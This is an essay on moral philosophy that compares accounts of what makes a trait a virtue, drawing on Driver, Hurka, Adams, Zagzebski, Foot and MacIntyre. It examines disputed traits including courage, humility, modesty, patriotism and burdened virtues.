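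Hartman's comparison is persuasive. The Mutors have good reason to want beaters among them, but wanting someone's services is different from thinking he is a good person. If a painless injection had the same effect, the parents would presumably be glad never to see the beaters again. In *Value Approaches to Virtue and Vice*, Perrine offers a compromise in which a trait is a virtue only if its typical actions and typical attitudes are both good. He calls the beaters' trait "imperfect", meaning that it is neither a virtue, nor a vice, nor neutral. He puts the abolitionist John Brown's violent fervour against slavery in the same category.

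Some evidence supports Driver. *Consequentialism and Virtue*, by Hartman and Bronson, cites experiments by Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely, who found that when people without philosophical training judge whether a trait is a virtue, they give more weight to whether it produces good than to whether it involves good intentions. However, good intentions can matter less than results and still be necessary for virtue.

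### Changing circumstances and numbers

Whether a trait produces good depends on where and when people have it. Driver's main example is chastity in women. She considers the theory that men would not support children unless they were confident of being the fathers, so that women's chastity prevented a social disaster. Contraception and paternity tests have since reduced the danger, and people have largely stopped calling chastity a virtue. If the theory is correct, chastity was once a virtue and then ceased to be one. But Driver also considers that the theory may be false and that the restrictions on women may always have done more harm than good. In that case chastity was never a virtue, and people were wrong about it for centuries. Historical evidence would be needed to decide between these accounts.

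Driver applies the usefulness test to traits that people still admire. She says generosity to the needy would not be a virtue if it turned out to ruin their characters in the long run. She also accepts that Jane Bennet's blind charity would not be a virtue in Nazi Germany. Hartman and Bronson report that critics object that someone could then become a better or worse person by travelling into a new setting without noticing. Driver could compare a virtue to a warm coat, which is useful in Norway and useless in Egypt, but we give people credit for their virtues in a way that we don't give coats credit for keeping anyone warm.

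Luck causes a related problem. Hartman and Bronson retell Ben Bradley's story of a malicious man called Lucky, who sneezes whenever he tries to insult someone and whose shots at people are blocked by passing birds. If he is the only malicious person in his world, malice does no harm there, and on Driver's definition it is not a vice. Hartman and Bronson propose also counting what a trait would do in possible situations close to the actual one. Lucky's malice is then a vice, because he could easily have hurt somebody. This repair is sensible, but we have to decide which possibilities are close. For example, a world without reliable contraception might be close enough to make chastity a virtue again.

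Whether a trait is a virtue can also depend on how many people have it. In *Some Virtues Become Vices When Too Many People Possess Them*, Astola, Bland and Alfano begin with deference to other people's judgement. Francis Galton found that when eight hundred people at a livestock fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average of their guesses was only one pound out. A wise person might therefore trust the crowd more than herself. But the average was accurate because people had guessed independently. If everyone had waited to hear what the others thought, the crowd's judgement would not have been worth trusting.

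Their other examples include thrift and mercy. Thrift helps a household but can depress an economy if every household stops spending. Mercy seems right when a policeman stops a father who is driving his children to school without his licence, sees that he is close to tears, and lets him go with a warning. But if every officer always did the same, people might stop obeying the traffic laws. Astola and colleagues conclude that a group may do better with a mixture of forgiving and vindictive people, although they warn that societies already expect more forgiveness from women than from men.

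Timothy Sommers objected in the discussion below their article that a properly merciful officer would know when there was too much mercy, so the officers in the example are not really virtuous. One reply was that this standard is very demanding, because people would have to become stern on moving to a lenient town and lenient on moving to a stern one. Alfano added that traits are very hard to change, so it makes sense to ask how to combine the flawed people we have.

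Sommers's objection works for Aristotelians, who can leave such adjustments to practical wisdom. It does not help Driver, because she counts a trait's effects across everyone who has it in a given setting. If mercy spread until it did more harm than good on average, it would stop being a virtue even in the first merciful officer, who had not changed. A better test for such cases might be whether *one more* merciful person would help, but then the list of virtues would vary with every town's needs.

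### Hurka and Adams on being for the good

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) distinguishes two kinds of value that might make a state virtuous: its tendency to promote some other good, and a value that it has in itself. Thomas Hurka, in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), defends an account of the second kind. He starts with a short list of things that are good in themselves, such as pleasure, knowledge and achievement, and corresponding evils, such as pain. He then adds principles about attitudes to these things:

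1. Loving something good for itself is good.
2. Loving something evil for itself is evil.
3. Hating something good for itself is evil.
4. Hating something evil for itself is good.

"Loving" here covers wanting something, working for it and being pleased by it. Suppose a man's neighbour recovers from a painful illness. If he is glad for her, he loves something good, which is benevolence. If her recovery annoys him, he hates something good, as envious people do. While she was ill, he might have been sorry, which is compassion, or pleased, which is malice. Compassion is painful, but Hurka counts it as good because it is the right attitude to her pain.

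The principles apply to their own results. Since the neighbour's pleasure is good, the man's delight in it is good. If his daughter admires him for that delight, she loves something good, so her admiration is good too. The same reasoning explains why it is bad to enjoy watching someone be cruel, even for a person who would never be cruel herself.

Hurka also thinks that people should love things in proportion to how good they are, which lets him distinguish three groups of vices. Malice is a love of evil, callousness is indifference to things that deserve a response, and selfishness is caring too much about one's own good compared with everyone else's. Cowardice is another failure of proportion, because a coward cares more about his safety than about something much more important, and courage is the corresponding virtue.

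Under these principles, the Mutors' trait is a vice however long the children live, because the beaters love pain for its own sake. Hurka can also count a kind man as virtuous when a tyrant has locked him up alone for life and he can do no good to anybody. *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* contrasts Hurka's view with that of instrumentalists, who identify virtuous motives as those that lead to right acts, and that of virtue ethicists, who identify right acts through virtuous motives. Hurka relates rightness and virtue separately to a more basic moral notion, so his principles offer little to a virtue ethicist who wants virtue to be the basic notion.

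Hurka's principles also omit or change some ordinary virtues, such as wit. A comedian may love giving people pleasure, but people who aren't funny can love this just as much, and the skill that makes him witty is not an attitude. Hurka applies the principles first to particular attitudes, such as a single moment of compassion, whereas most philosophers reserve the word "virtue" for a settled trait.

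A test for virtue could accept either good effects or good attitudes. Luke Russell, in *What Even Consequentialists Should Say About the Virtues* (2007), argues that a trait is a virtue if it has instrumental value or is valuable in itself. Perrine objects that if the same goes for vices, the beaters' trait is both a virtue, because of its effects, and a vice, because of the attitude it contains, which he thinks is absurd. It would at least make the list awkward to use as a guide.

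Robert Adams defines virtue as lasting excellence in *being for* the good. For him, being for something can mean respecting it or taking its side symbolically, as well as wanting or promoting it. A woman who lights a candle every week for prisoners she cannot help is for their freedom in this sense. Because virtue requires excellence, a mild preference for other people's happiness is good but not admirable enough to be a virtue. Adams can therefore avoid an objection to Driver that Hartman and Bronson mention, that almost any trait will do slightly more good than harm or slightly more harm than good, so nearly every trait would count as a virtue or a vice.

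Adams's standard is rightly demanding, but it requires judging which attitudes are excellent. Two people who agree that work is good may still disagree about whether a man who works every weekend shows excellent or excessive devotion to it. Adams offers no formula for deciding this, and perhaps no one could.

Hurka and Adams both need to know what is good before they can list any virtues, and people disagree about that. On Hurka's principles, the curiosity of a woman who studies beetles purely to understand them is a virtue if knowledge is good in itself. If pleasure is the only good, her curiosity is not a virtue, because she loves something that has no value in itself. In *The Best Things in Life*, a later book, Hurka names pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship as the best things, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Anyone who counts friendship as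 a good has a reason to count devotion to one's friends as a virtue. Similarly, someone who thinks that wild nature has value in itself can criticise the hiker who tramples rare flowers, and someone who thinks that holiness has value can defend the monks.

Neither Hurka's principles nor Adams's definition can settle whether there is a God who deserves piety, so they cannot give the same list of virtues to people who disagree about that. Driver's account has the same difficulty, since people who disagree about what is good will also disagree about whether a trait produces it. This is less of a defect than it may seem, because two people who quarrel about whether piety is a virtue may make more progress by asking whether such a God exists.

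### Zagzebski's exemplars

In *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017), the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski tries to start with particular people instead of a theory of what is good. Her model comes from the philosophy of language. People could point to some gold and use "gold" to mean whatever was the same stuff, long before chemists knew that it is the element with 79 protons. Similarly, she thinks, we can point to people we admire, whom she calls *exemplars*, and use "a good person" to mean someone like them. We then study their lives, through stories and psychology, to find out what makes them admirable. On her view, the virtues are the traits we admire them for.

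One of her exemplars is Leopold Socha, a sewer worker in Lwów who hid a group of Jews in the sewers for more than a year during the German occupation. We might learn from him that courage and compassion are virtues, without first deciding whether courage is good for the courageous. Socha had also been a thief, and at first he took money for his help, though he carried on when the money ran out. Nobody concludes that theft is a virtue, but his experience of hiding things from the police was probably useful, and we can't tell from admiring him whether his cunning counts as a virtue. To decide, we have to admire some of his traits and not others, which means relying on judgments about the traits as much as on admiration for the person.

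People also admire much besides character. Perrine gives the examples of good cooks and punctual colleagues. Zagzebski distinguishes admiration for inborn talents from admiration for acquired excellences, and says that only the second makes us want to imitate what we admire. Hume would doubt that we can separate the inborn from the acquired, since a brave man may have been born bold. Driver would doubt the link between admiration and imitation. She admires people who risk their lives for strangers, but she would hesitate to recommend this to her children.

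A more serious objection is that people have often admired ruthlessness, which would be a virtue if virtues were whatever traits we admire. Crowds cheered Roman generals who led captives through the streets in chains, and for centuries schoolboys learned to admire Alexander the Great, who destroyed Thebes and sold most of the survivors into slavery.

Zagzebski replies that admiration can be mistaken, just as people can mistake fool's gold for gold. She says we should trust it only when it survives careful reflection, over time and in light of what other people feel. Her own admiration for Jean Vanier turned out to be mistaken. She had chosen him as an exemplar because he founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. In 2020, the year after his death, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche found that he had used his position to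 draw at least six women into abusive sexual relationships. Most of his admirers stopped admiring him, but they still admired the kind of care he had seemed to show.

Unlike Vanier's admirers, Alexander's knew the relevant facts. They knew what he did to Thebes, and many admired him for being able to do it. More reflection might have changed their minds if they had imagined the sack of the city from inside one of its houses. But they might also have reflected for years among others who admired conquest, and gone on admiring it. A chemist can settle a dispute about whether something is gold, but we have no similar test for whether someone is admirable. If we say that Alexander's admirers did not reflect *properly* because they ignored the suffering of the Thebans, we are assuming that compassion is a virtue, which we were hoping to learn from exemplars.

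Zagzebski could accept this much circularity, as Hursthouse does with her picture of sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. Learning about a life like Socha's can still change someone's list, since a reader who thought that only respectable people had much virtue might revise her opinion. Exemplars therefore seem better at correcting or adding to an existing list than at settling a dispute between two groups with different heroes.

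### Four traits under five tests

The table below compares the tests on particular traits, which is more informative than comparing them in general. Hume gave all the verdicts listed for him, and Driver gave hers on courage and chastity; the other entries show what each test seems to imply. "Contested" marks a verdict that people who accept the test could reasonably dispute. Courage does well on every test, but chastity is disputed for a different reason in each column. To judge chastity, Driver's readers need to know some social history, Hurka's need to decide whether it involves the love of some real good, and Zagzebski's need to decide whose admiration to trust.

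| Trait | Flourishing (Hursthouse) | Useful or agreeable (Hume) | Good consequences (Driver) | Good attitudes (Hurka and Adams) | Admiration (Zagzebski) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wit | Contested: it adds to enjoyment and good company, but people can live well without it | Passes, as agreeable to others | Probably passes; contested where jokes mostly humiliate people | Contested: the wish to amuse may pass, but being funny is a skill | Contested: it may be an inborn talent |
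| Courage | Passes, although it can get its possessor killed | Passes | Passes, even when impulsive | Passes when it serves an important good; contested in a bad cause | Passes; contested in conquerors |
| Chastity | Contested: people disagree about whether it belongs to a good human life | Passes, as useful to society, although celibacy fails | Contested: perhaps a virtue once, but not now | Contested: depends on whether it expresses love of a real good, such as fidelity or holiness | Contested: admirers disagree even after reflection |
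| Industriousness | Passes as a remedy for idleness; contested when work crowds out the rest of life | Passes, as useful to its possessor | Probably passes; contested if too many people overwork | Passes if achievement is good and the work is worth doing | Contested: people may admire what the work achieves more than the effort |

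## Five disputed traits and what each dispute turns on

Courage passes all five tests in the table, but two of its entries include warnings, one about bad causes and one about conquerors. Philosophers who agree that courage is a virtue can still disagree about whether a brave murderer has that virtue. The dispute about patriotism is different because some people doubt that patriotism is a virtue in anybody. Arguments and evidence that help with one dispute may be useless for the other.

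### Courage in a bad cause

Courage is disputed as a virtue because it can make a wrongdoer more dangerous. A frightened soldier who carries explosives across a river under fire, for an army that has come to enslave the people on the far bank, has the same steadiness that we praise in the defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on virtue ethics gives the example of a desperado whose bravery lets him do far more wicked things than he could if he were timid. Courage seems especially open to this problem. The same article says that children with a natural impulse to give things away or tell the truth are usually nice children, but makes an exception for children who are naturally fearless.

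In "Virtues and Vices", Philippa Foot argued that a fearless murderer's courage is a virtue, but that it "is not operating as a virtue" when he kills. She compared courage to a poison. Arsenic is a poison, but it does not act as one everywhere, and someone may swallow a little without harm. "Poison" names a power to do harm, and she thought "courage" names a power to produce good actions and good desires. In her view, the comparison also explains why we readily say that the murder *took courage* but hesitate to call it *an act of courage*. *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, quotes the passage.

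According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), Foot made an exception in 1989 for cases where the evil end is distant from the action. We may speak of an act of courage, for example, when a man fighting in an unjust war risks his life to save his companions. This seems right, though it is hard to say how distant the evil has to be, since a soldier who rescues a wounded friend also returns a rifleman to the unjust war.

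The encyclopedia's article takes Foot to mean that courage is mastery of fear in the pursuit of good ends, and that without good ends such mastery is only something like daring. That is a stronger claim than the one about poison. Arsenic that happens to do no harm is still a poison, so by that comparison the murderer has real courage, but on the article's reading he has only something that looks like it. Chappell, who cites Foot in *Utrum sit una tantum vera enumeratio virtutum moralium*, takes a view in between, granting such people much of the structure of courage but not its love of the good.

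A reader of the blog post disagreed with Foot and found something to admire in the courage and self-discipline of a Nazi who gives his life for his cause. Most of us would prefer Nazis to be spineless, because then they would fail, but the reader did not think this was a reason to deny that the man has a virtue. Noticing virtues in bad people may even be good for us, since it reminds us that we have something in common with them. Robert Adams's theory supports this view. If courage is the strength to govern oneself by whatever one cares about, the soldier crossing the river has plenty of it.

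The blog's author replied that anyone who rejects Foot's answer needs another account of what is characteristic of virtues, one that still fits a Nazi's courage. Adams can offer one, since he thinks self-government is an excellence in its own right. Foot's answer also faces an objection. At most one side in a war is in the right, and often neither is, so most acts of bravery in battle may well have served bad causes. She could answer that "characteristic" does not mean "usual", since bobcats characteristically have four legs whatever the statistics are. But then she needs some other reason to think that courage characteristically produces good action rather than successful action of any kind.

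Neither side thinks the soldier should cross the river, but they disagree about whether the bravery of crossing counts in favour of it at all. If courage is a virtue even here, the rule "do what is courageous" gives him a reason to go, though the injustice of the war heavily outweighs that reason. On Foot's view, the rule gives him no reason to go, because crossing is not an act of courage.

### Humility

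People who argue about humility are often thinking of different traits. One person means having a low opinion of oneself, like a monk who considers himself the least of men. Another means being free from concern with status, like a scholar who never thinks about prizes. A third means acknowledging one's limitations, like a doctor who says so when a case is beyond her. Someone could easily have one of these traits without the others.

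Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Humility*, argue that humility is owning one's limitations. They focus on humility in thinking and inquiry but apply the same idea to humility in general. One of their examples, from the writer Leah Hager Cohen, is a well-read woman called Mary. When somebody mentions a book as if everyone knows it, many people narrow their eyes and nod thoughtfully, but Mary says, "I don't know that book."

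The *Oxford English Dictionary*, which Whitcomb and colleagues quote, defines humility as "having a lowly opinion of oneself". One case for such an opinion is religious, because anyone may seem small beside God. Foot's view of humility as a corrective to conceit provides a secular case. But Whitcomb and colleagues point out that a man can underrate his strengths and still have no idea of his weaknesses, or become hostile when somebody mentions them. Such a man does not seem humble, whereas a woman who knows exactly how good she is and admits every mistake does.

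Robert Roberts and Jay Wood defend something closer to the scholar's trait. They explain humility through its opposites and list fourteen, including vanity, arrogance, snobbishness and self-righteousness. For them, a humble thinker cares unusually little about her own importance, largely because she cares so much about knowledge. Whitcomb and colleagues object with the case of Professor P, a brilliant philosopher too absorbed in his subject to think about status. They think he lacks humility because he covers up or explains away mistakes that others find in his work.

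Professor P is a slightly odd character, because a man who loved the truth and cared nothing for his standing ought to welcome corrections. Roberts and Wood could therefore suspect that he does care about his standing. A more convincing example is a woman in a male-dominated profession that pushes aside people without status. She cares about her status because neither she nor the family that depends on her can flourish without it, yet she is aware of her limitations and responds to them well. It would be unfair to call her less humble than a colleague who doesn't need to care about status.

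On the limitations-owning account, a humble person notices her limitations when they matter and responds to them in four ways. She believes she has them, admits them to others when she should, cares about them, and regrets them without becoming hostile. Someone can be aware of a limitation without owning it, because any of these responses can be missing. For example, a newly promoted associate dean who is terrible at budgets overspends and blames his staff, and a student cheerfully agrees that he can't construct an essay but sees no reason to do anything about it.

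Whitcomb and colleagues also distinguish having intellectual humility from having it as a virtue. A greedy manager might train himself in all four responses because his company values humility. They would call him intellectually humble but deny that his humility is an intellectual virtue, since he wants a promotion rather than knowledge.

One objection is that a person might own all her limitations and still boast constantly about her strengths. Whitcomb and colleagues answer that a fully rational person could not do this. If she accepts that five per cent of people have better memories than hers, she must also accept that the other ninety-five per cent have worse ones, and take the right attitude to both facts. They concede that someone less rational could be humble and arrogant at once. Critics also object that humble people are respectful and not domineering, which seems to have more to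 do with other people than with one's own limitations. Baehr (2022), in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, replies that some of this respect belongs to other virtues, and that owning one's limitations, properly understood, already involves how one treats people.

Separating the three traits removes part of the conflict between Aristotle's list and Franklin's. For Whitcomb and colleagues, humility is the right attitude to one's limitations and proper pride is the right attitude to one's strengths, so the same person can have both. They describe a student who stays quiet in class because she wrongly thinks she has nothing to offer. She needs more proper pride, not less humility about her real limitations, and Aristotle could have said the same of the man he calls unduly humble.

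The rest of the conflict is real. Aristotle's proud man cares about honour and thinks he deserves a great deal of it, so he has neither the scholar's indifference to status nor the monk's low opinion of himself. Anyone deciding whether humility belongs on the list therefore has to consider each trait separately. Almost everyone would agree that owning one's limitations is good. Whether indifference to status is good depends on how much honour is worth, and whether the monk's low opinion of himself is good may depend on what he believes about God.

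### Modesty

Many philosophers treat "modesty" and "humility" as two names for one trait, and those who separate them disagree about how they differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* (2018), Aaron Ben-Ze'ev and A. T. Nuyen think humility involves underrating oneself and modesty does not, while Julia Driver thinks the reverse. Driver's view of modesty has received the most attention because it conflicts with a common view of what virtue is.

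Driver defines modesty as a disposition to underestimate one's worth to a limited extent, even when the evidence is available. A modest violinist may think she is quite good when she is superb. The definition explains why "I am modest" sounds strange, since a person who knew she was underrating herself would stop. It also distinguishes modesty from false modesty, in which someone knows how good she is and pretends otherwise. In *The Virtues of Ignorance*, a chapter of *Uneasy Virtue*, Driver groups modesty with impulsive courage, blind charity and certain kinds of trust and forgiveness. Some of these virtues do not require people to know they are acting rightly, and others require them not to know something.

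On Driver's general theory of virtue, a trait that involves ignorance can still be a virtue if it does enough good, for example by making other people less jealous. But if every virtue requires practical wisdom, a trait that consists partly in a mistake about oneself cannot be a virtue. Jason Brennan's *Modesty without Illusion* (2007) describes how traditional defenders of practical wisdom deny that modesty is a virtue, while Driver denies that virtue requires practical wisdom. The two sides could agree on every detail of the violinist's character and still disagree about whether the trait is a virtue, because they use different criteria for virtue.

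Other philosophers try to avoid the stand-off by describing modesty differently. Owen Flanagan argues that a modest person need only avoid *over*estimating herself. The violinist may know precisely how good she is, and ideally she will. This account makes modesty compatible with practical wisdom, but avoiding overestimation does not seem to be enough, because she could judge her playing accurately and still tell everyone she meets, at length, how good it is.

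Driver's account also has trouble with boasters. Woodcock (1999), reviewing an exchange between Driver and G. F. Schueler, discusses Albert, the third-best physicist in the world, who thinks he is the fifth best and brags to his colleagues about it. Driver says that Albert is modest but that his modesty is not functioning normally, which is much like what Foot says about the murderer's courage. Woodcock finds this hard to believe, since Albert might rank himself fifth only because he is careless at arithmetic, and be a complete braggart otherwise.

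A boaster can therefore have either the accurate belief that Flanagan permits or the low one that Driver requires, which suggests that modesty is not a belief about oneself. Nicolas Bommarito thinks it is a matter of attention. His modest person has a reason for not dwelling on her good qualities, and when she does think of them, she tends to think of what produced them, such as good teachers, supportive parents and luck. The violinist may know that she is superb, but during a concert she thinks about the music, and afterwards about the teacher who gave her free lessons. "I am modest" usually sounds strange because the speaker is dwelling on a good quality of hers. But Bommarito points out that if other people insist on discussing someone's modesty in front of her, she may admit to it just so that the conversation can move on.

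Brennan's own solution also seems to depend on attention. He suggests that modest people measure themselves against an ideal and others against how people ordinarily are. A kind woman can then correctly believe that she is not very good, compared with a saint, and that her neighbour is good, compared with most people. But she could easily compare herself with her neighbour on the same scale, and if she is modest, she probably doesn't bother to.

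Bommarito's trait could pass both tests. It involves no mistake, so it is compatible with practical wisdom, and it probably eases jealousy at least as well as underrating oneself does. The violinist sometimes has to consider how good she is, for instance when she decides whether to audition for a famous orchestra, but she can do that and still rarely think about her talent.

Even if Bommarito is right about modesty, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey notes that Driver can still challenge Aristotelians with a weaker claim, that virtue is *compatible* with ignorance. Suppose another violinist really does underrate herself, and everyone around her is happier for it. An Aristotelian has to say that her error is a flaw, however charming, while Driver can say that it is part of a virtue. The actual effects matter here as well, because a musician who underrates herself may never audition,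 and audiences would then miss the chance to hear her.

Driver's test also makes it hard for her to dismiss false modesty. She thinks people find it condescending, but Woodcock agrees with Schueler that this objection fails when nobody detects the false modesty. He thinks modest people often do know about their talents and choose not to parade them at other people's expense. In his view, modesty is valuable because it stops people from feeling inferior and discourages unhealthy competition. He therefore rejects Schueler's view that a modest person does not care at all whether others are impressed. Woodcock thinks somebody so indifferent would look "less virtuous than sociopathic".

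An article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research in which Canadians considered it dishonest to hide one's good deeds, while Chinese adults approved of the deception and disapproved of telling the truth in the same situations. If modesty is a virtue because of its social effects, pretending not to have made a donation might be a virtue in China and a fault in Canada. But if it is a virtue because it expresses a certain attitude to oneself, the reason for the pretence matters more than the pretence itself.

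### Patriotism

Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known modern defence of patriotism in "Is Patriotism a Virtue?", a 1984 lecture. He defined patriotism as loyalty to a particular nation that only its own members can have. Someone who supports France because it champions liberty is not a patriot in this sense, since he would owe the same support to any other country that championed it equally well. A French patriot values France's achievements partly because they are France's.

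Patriotism of this kind conflicts with a common view of morality, on which people should make moral judgements impartially. An impartial judge has no reason to prefer one nation's interests merely because she was born there. MacIntyre replied that nobody learns morality in that impartial form. A child learns the rules of a particular community and comes to see their point through the goods that people pursue together there. As an adult, she still needs others to correct and encourage her, and she may lose her hold on morality if she cuts herself off from the community. On this argument, loyalty to one's community is a condition of having the other virtues.

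MacIntyre admitted that a patriot exempts something from criticism, but he thought the exemption covers only the nation as a continuing project, not its government or present policies. His example was Adam von Trott, a German diplomat whom the Nazis executed after the 1944 attempt to kill Hitler. Von Trott worked against the regime from inside Germany because he wanted to save his country, not just see it defeated. But he had to appear loyal to the regime, and this unavoidably helped the Nazis. MacIntyre accepted that patriotism is a permanent source of moral danger.

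The weakest part of his argument is the step from a community to a nation. People may learn morality from a family, a village or a church, but a nation of a hundred million strangers is very different. People can also stay moral without staying loyal to those who taught them. A woman who learned honesty from her father may owe him gratitude, but she does not lose her honesty if she stops taking his side.

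In "Patriotism as Bad Faith" (2005), Simon Keller thinks a patriot is attached to her country and also believes it deserves her loyalty because it has fine qualities, such as freedom or courage. He objects that she holds this belief because she is loyal, rather than because she has looked at the evidence impartially, and that she cannot admit this to herself without undermining the belief.

Suppose a patriot reads that her country's army once massacred prisoners in a colony. She would have believed the historian if the army had been another country's, but instead she looks for flaws in his sources and tells herself she is only being careful. Keller calls this bad faith and concludes that patriotism is not a virtue. He contrasts it with love for one's parents, which does not have to rest on a belief that they are better than other parents, so a daughter can accept bad news about her father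 and still love him.

A defender of patriotism can point out that von Trott had few illusions about what Germany had become. Patriots are sometimes bitterly ashamed of their countries, and they would hardly feel that way without being attached to them. Keller can reply that people who love a country without thinking well of it are not patriots in his sense. The disagreement would then be partly about how to use the word.

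We would still need to know whether people who are loyal to a country judge its history less honestly, and whether their loyalty would survive if they judged it honestly. Psychologists could investigate both questions. If they found that national loyalty always requires a little self-deception, MacIntyre's supporters might accept that for the sake of a shared life that sustains everyone's morality, but Keller would not. Driver could count the mildly deluded patriot's loyalty as a virtue, provided that it does more good than harm, just as she could count the modesty of the violinist who underrates herself. Anyone who thinks that honesty about one's own country matters more than belonging to it will leave such loyalty off the list.

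### Burdened virtues

Lisa Tessman's *Burdened Virtues* (2005) is about traits that people need in order to resist oppression but that damage their own lives. Tessman keeps Aristotle's link between virtue and flourishing but argues that under oppression, a person may have good moral reasons to develop a trait that does not help her flourish and may even prevent her from flourishing.

A woman who organises farm workers in a district where the landowners control the police might have learned to trust almost nobody, to miss her children's birthdays for meetings, and to carry on when her friends are in prison. Without people like her the union would collapse. But her marriage has ended, she sleeps badly, and she can no longer relax with anyone. This is worse than the bad luck of a brave soldier who loses a leg to an enemy shell, because her own suspicion and single-mindedness cause much of the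 damage to her life.

Tessman discusses several traits of this kind, including fierce loyalty to one's group and the anger that sustains resistance. Perhaps her most troubling example is sensitivity to other people's suffering. Where there is a lot of suffering, someone who responds to it fully will live in anguish, and she can protect herself only by becoming indifferent to much of it. Aristotle's advice to find the mean does not help if every point between anguish and indifference is bad for the person or callous towards others.

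The best case for counting the organiser's traits as virtues is that she is right to have them. They are the best traits available to her, they aim at a world in which people like her could flourish, and those who know what she has done admire her. But her suspicion seems to fail Hursthouse's test, since she would probably flourish more without it. We might call it a useful injury, like the calluses on a labourer's hands. Praising it as a virtue also carries some risk, because people may come to expect such sacrifices from the oppressed and forget to ask who made them necessary.

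An Aristotelian might answer that real virtue includes practical wisdom, and that a wise organiser would know when to stop. Sometimes this is good advice, and she probably could have gone to one or two of the birthdays. But it works only if some amount of suspicion is enough to protect the union without harming her, and Tessman's point is that there may be no such amount.

Foot changed her mind on this question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article about her, she argued in 1959 that cultivating the virtues is always in a person's own interest. By 1978 she accepted that some virtues, such as justice and charity, may at times benefit only other people. The organiser's traits fail the earlier standard but could pass the later one, since they benefit the other farm workers and their children.

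Whether the traits are virtues also depends on the conditions people live in. If the union wins and the district becomes a fair place to live, the organiser's grandchildren will not need her suspicion, and it would spoil their friendships. Suspicion is like shame in this respect, which Aristotle thought only conditionally good. But shame is appropriate for people who have done wrong themselves, whereas the organiser needs her suspicion because of what other people have done.

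### Words, facts and values

A simple way to find out what a dispute is about is to stop using the disputed word and see whether people still disagree. If we do this with "courage", most of the argument about the soldier disappears. Foot and her critic can both say that he mastered his fear, that he served an evil cause, and that he should have stayed on his own side of the river. They may still disagree about whether to admire his self-command, which is a question of value but a small part of what they seemed to be arguing about.

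If people avoided the word "humility" and said whether they meant low self-regard, indifference to status, or owning one's limitations, much of the dispute would turn out to be about what the word means. The remaining questions, about honour and about God, are serious but separate, so two people could agree on one and disagree on the other.

Philosophers disagree about what "modesty" means, but even if they dropped the word, they would still have to decide whether a mistake about oneself can ever be part of an excellent character, which is a question of value. Evidence would also help, because Driver's answer depends on whether underrating oneself makes life easier for other people, and on what harm it does. The dispute about patriotism also involves both fact and value, in a more serious form. The factual question is whether loyal citizens deceive themselves, and the question of value is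 how much their loyalty is worth if they do.

The dispute about burdened virtues is unusual because the two sides could agree on all the facts, including who gains from the organiser's traits and who suffers. They could also avoid the word "virtue" by saying that her traits are good for the farm workers and bad for her. But if her daughter asks whether she should try to become like her mother, the two sides will have to decide how much of her own happiness the daughter should give up for other people, and they may well answer differently.

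## Whether cultures have different virtues or different versions of the same ones

The organiser's daughter and her advisers at least share a language and many values. It is harder to tell what Homer's warriors and Franklin's neighbours in Philadelphia disagree about, even though both use a word we translate as "virtue". They may disagree about which traits are virtues, or they may be talking about different things.

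### MacIntyre's five lists

In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre (1981) makes a strong case that cultures with different lists of virtues are talking about different things, but he then rejects it. In a chapter also published as an article, *The Nature of the Virtues*, he compares the lists of Homer, Aristotle, the New Testament and Franklin with one he compiled from Jane Austen's novels. All five lists are Western, and he expects that Japanese or American Indian lists would make the differences greater.

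Some of the differences are in which qualities count as virtues. Homer praises a warrior who outdid his father "in every kind of virtue", and the first kind he mentions is running fast. Few people now would call that a virtue. We could translate Homer's word *aretē* as "excellence" instead, since speed is an excellence in a runner, but MacIntyre replies that there would still be a difference, because Homer would then have one concept and we would have another. Franklin treats the drive to acquire things as part of virtue, but most ancient Greeks would have considered it the vice of greed.

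The lists also rank virtues differently. Aristotle thinks nobody can have the other virtues of character without practical wisdom, while Austen thinks the same of constancy. Aristotle and Austen also disagree about which traits are virtues and which are imitations. Aristotle praises a man who is agreeable in company, but Austen thinks agreeableness is only a copy of *amiability*, which requires some real affection for people. A familiar name can acquire a new meaning, as when Franklin's rule of chastity permits sex "for health or offspring", which is not what earlier writers had meant by the word.

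MacIntyre thinks the writers he compares even have different ideas of what a virtue is. For Homer, it is a quality that enables someone to do what his social role requires, so we have to know what a warrior king does before we can say what his virtues are. For Aristotle and the New Testament, a virtue moves a person towards the proper end of human life, and exercising it is part of that end. Franklin regards virtues as means to success on earth and in heaven, and we can describe earthly success without mentioning virtue. Austen combines several of these ideas.

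The differences in items and ranking prove little by themselves, especially since MacIntyre had to put together two of the five lists himself, from poems and novels. The difference in concepts is more serious. If Homer used "virtue" to mean fitness for a role and Franklin used it to mean usefulness, they would not contradict each other, just as a person who says the bank is steep does not contradict one who says the bank has closed. But MacIntyre notices that each of these moralities is meant to apply to everybody. Odysseus looks down on the Cyclopes because they have no farms, assemblies or laws, and Aristotle looks down on barbarians because they have no city-state. Since both condemn outsiders for failing to meet their standards, they evidently think those standards apply to outsiders too.

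### Practices, whole lives and traditions

MacIntyre argues that the Western tradition does have a core concept of virtue, and he builds it up in three stages. He starts with a *practice*, a complex co-operative activity with its own standards of excellence and rewards. Chess, farming, physics and family life are practices, but tic-tac-toe and planting turnips are not. In his main example, an adult gives a seven-year-old candy for playing chess, and more if the child wins. As long as the child wants only the candy, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. But he may come to enjoy the analysis, imagination and competition that chess offers, and then cheating would defeat his own purpose. Candy, money and fame are external goods, which people can get in other ways. The pleasures of playing chess well are internal goods, which only chess or a very similar game can provide.

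MacIntyre first defines a virtue as an acquired quality that people need in order to achieve the internal goods of practices, and that tends to help them do so. A beginner at any practice has to listen to what others say about her mistakes, give those people the credit they deserve, and sometimes take risks. So every practice requires truthfulness, justice and courage, though MacIntyre allows that there may be other such virtues. Societies apply these three differently. Lutheran pietists taught their children always to tell everybody the truth, while traditional Bantu parents taught theirs not to tell it to unknown strangers, who might use it for witchcraft against the family. MacIntyre thinks both groups recognised truthfulness as a virtue.

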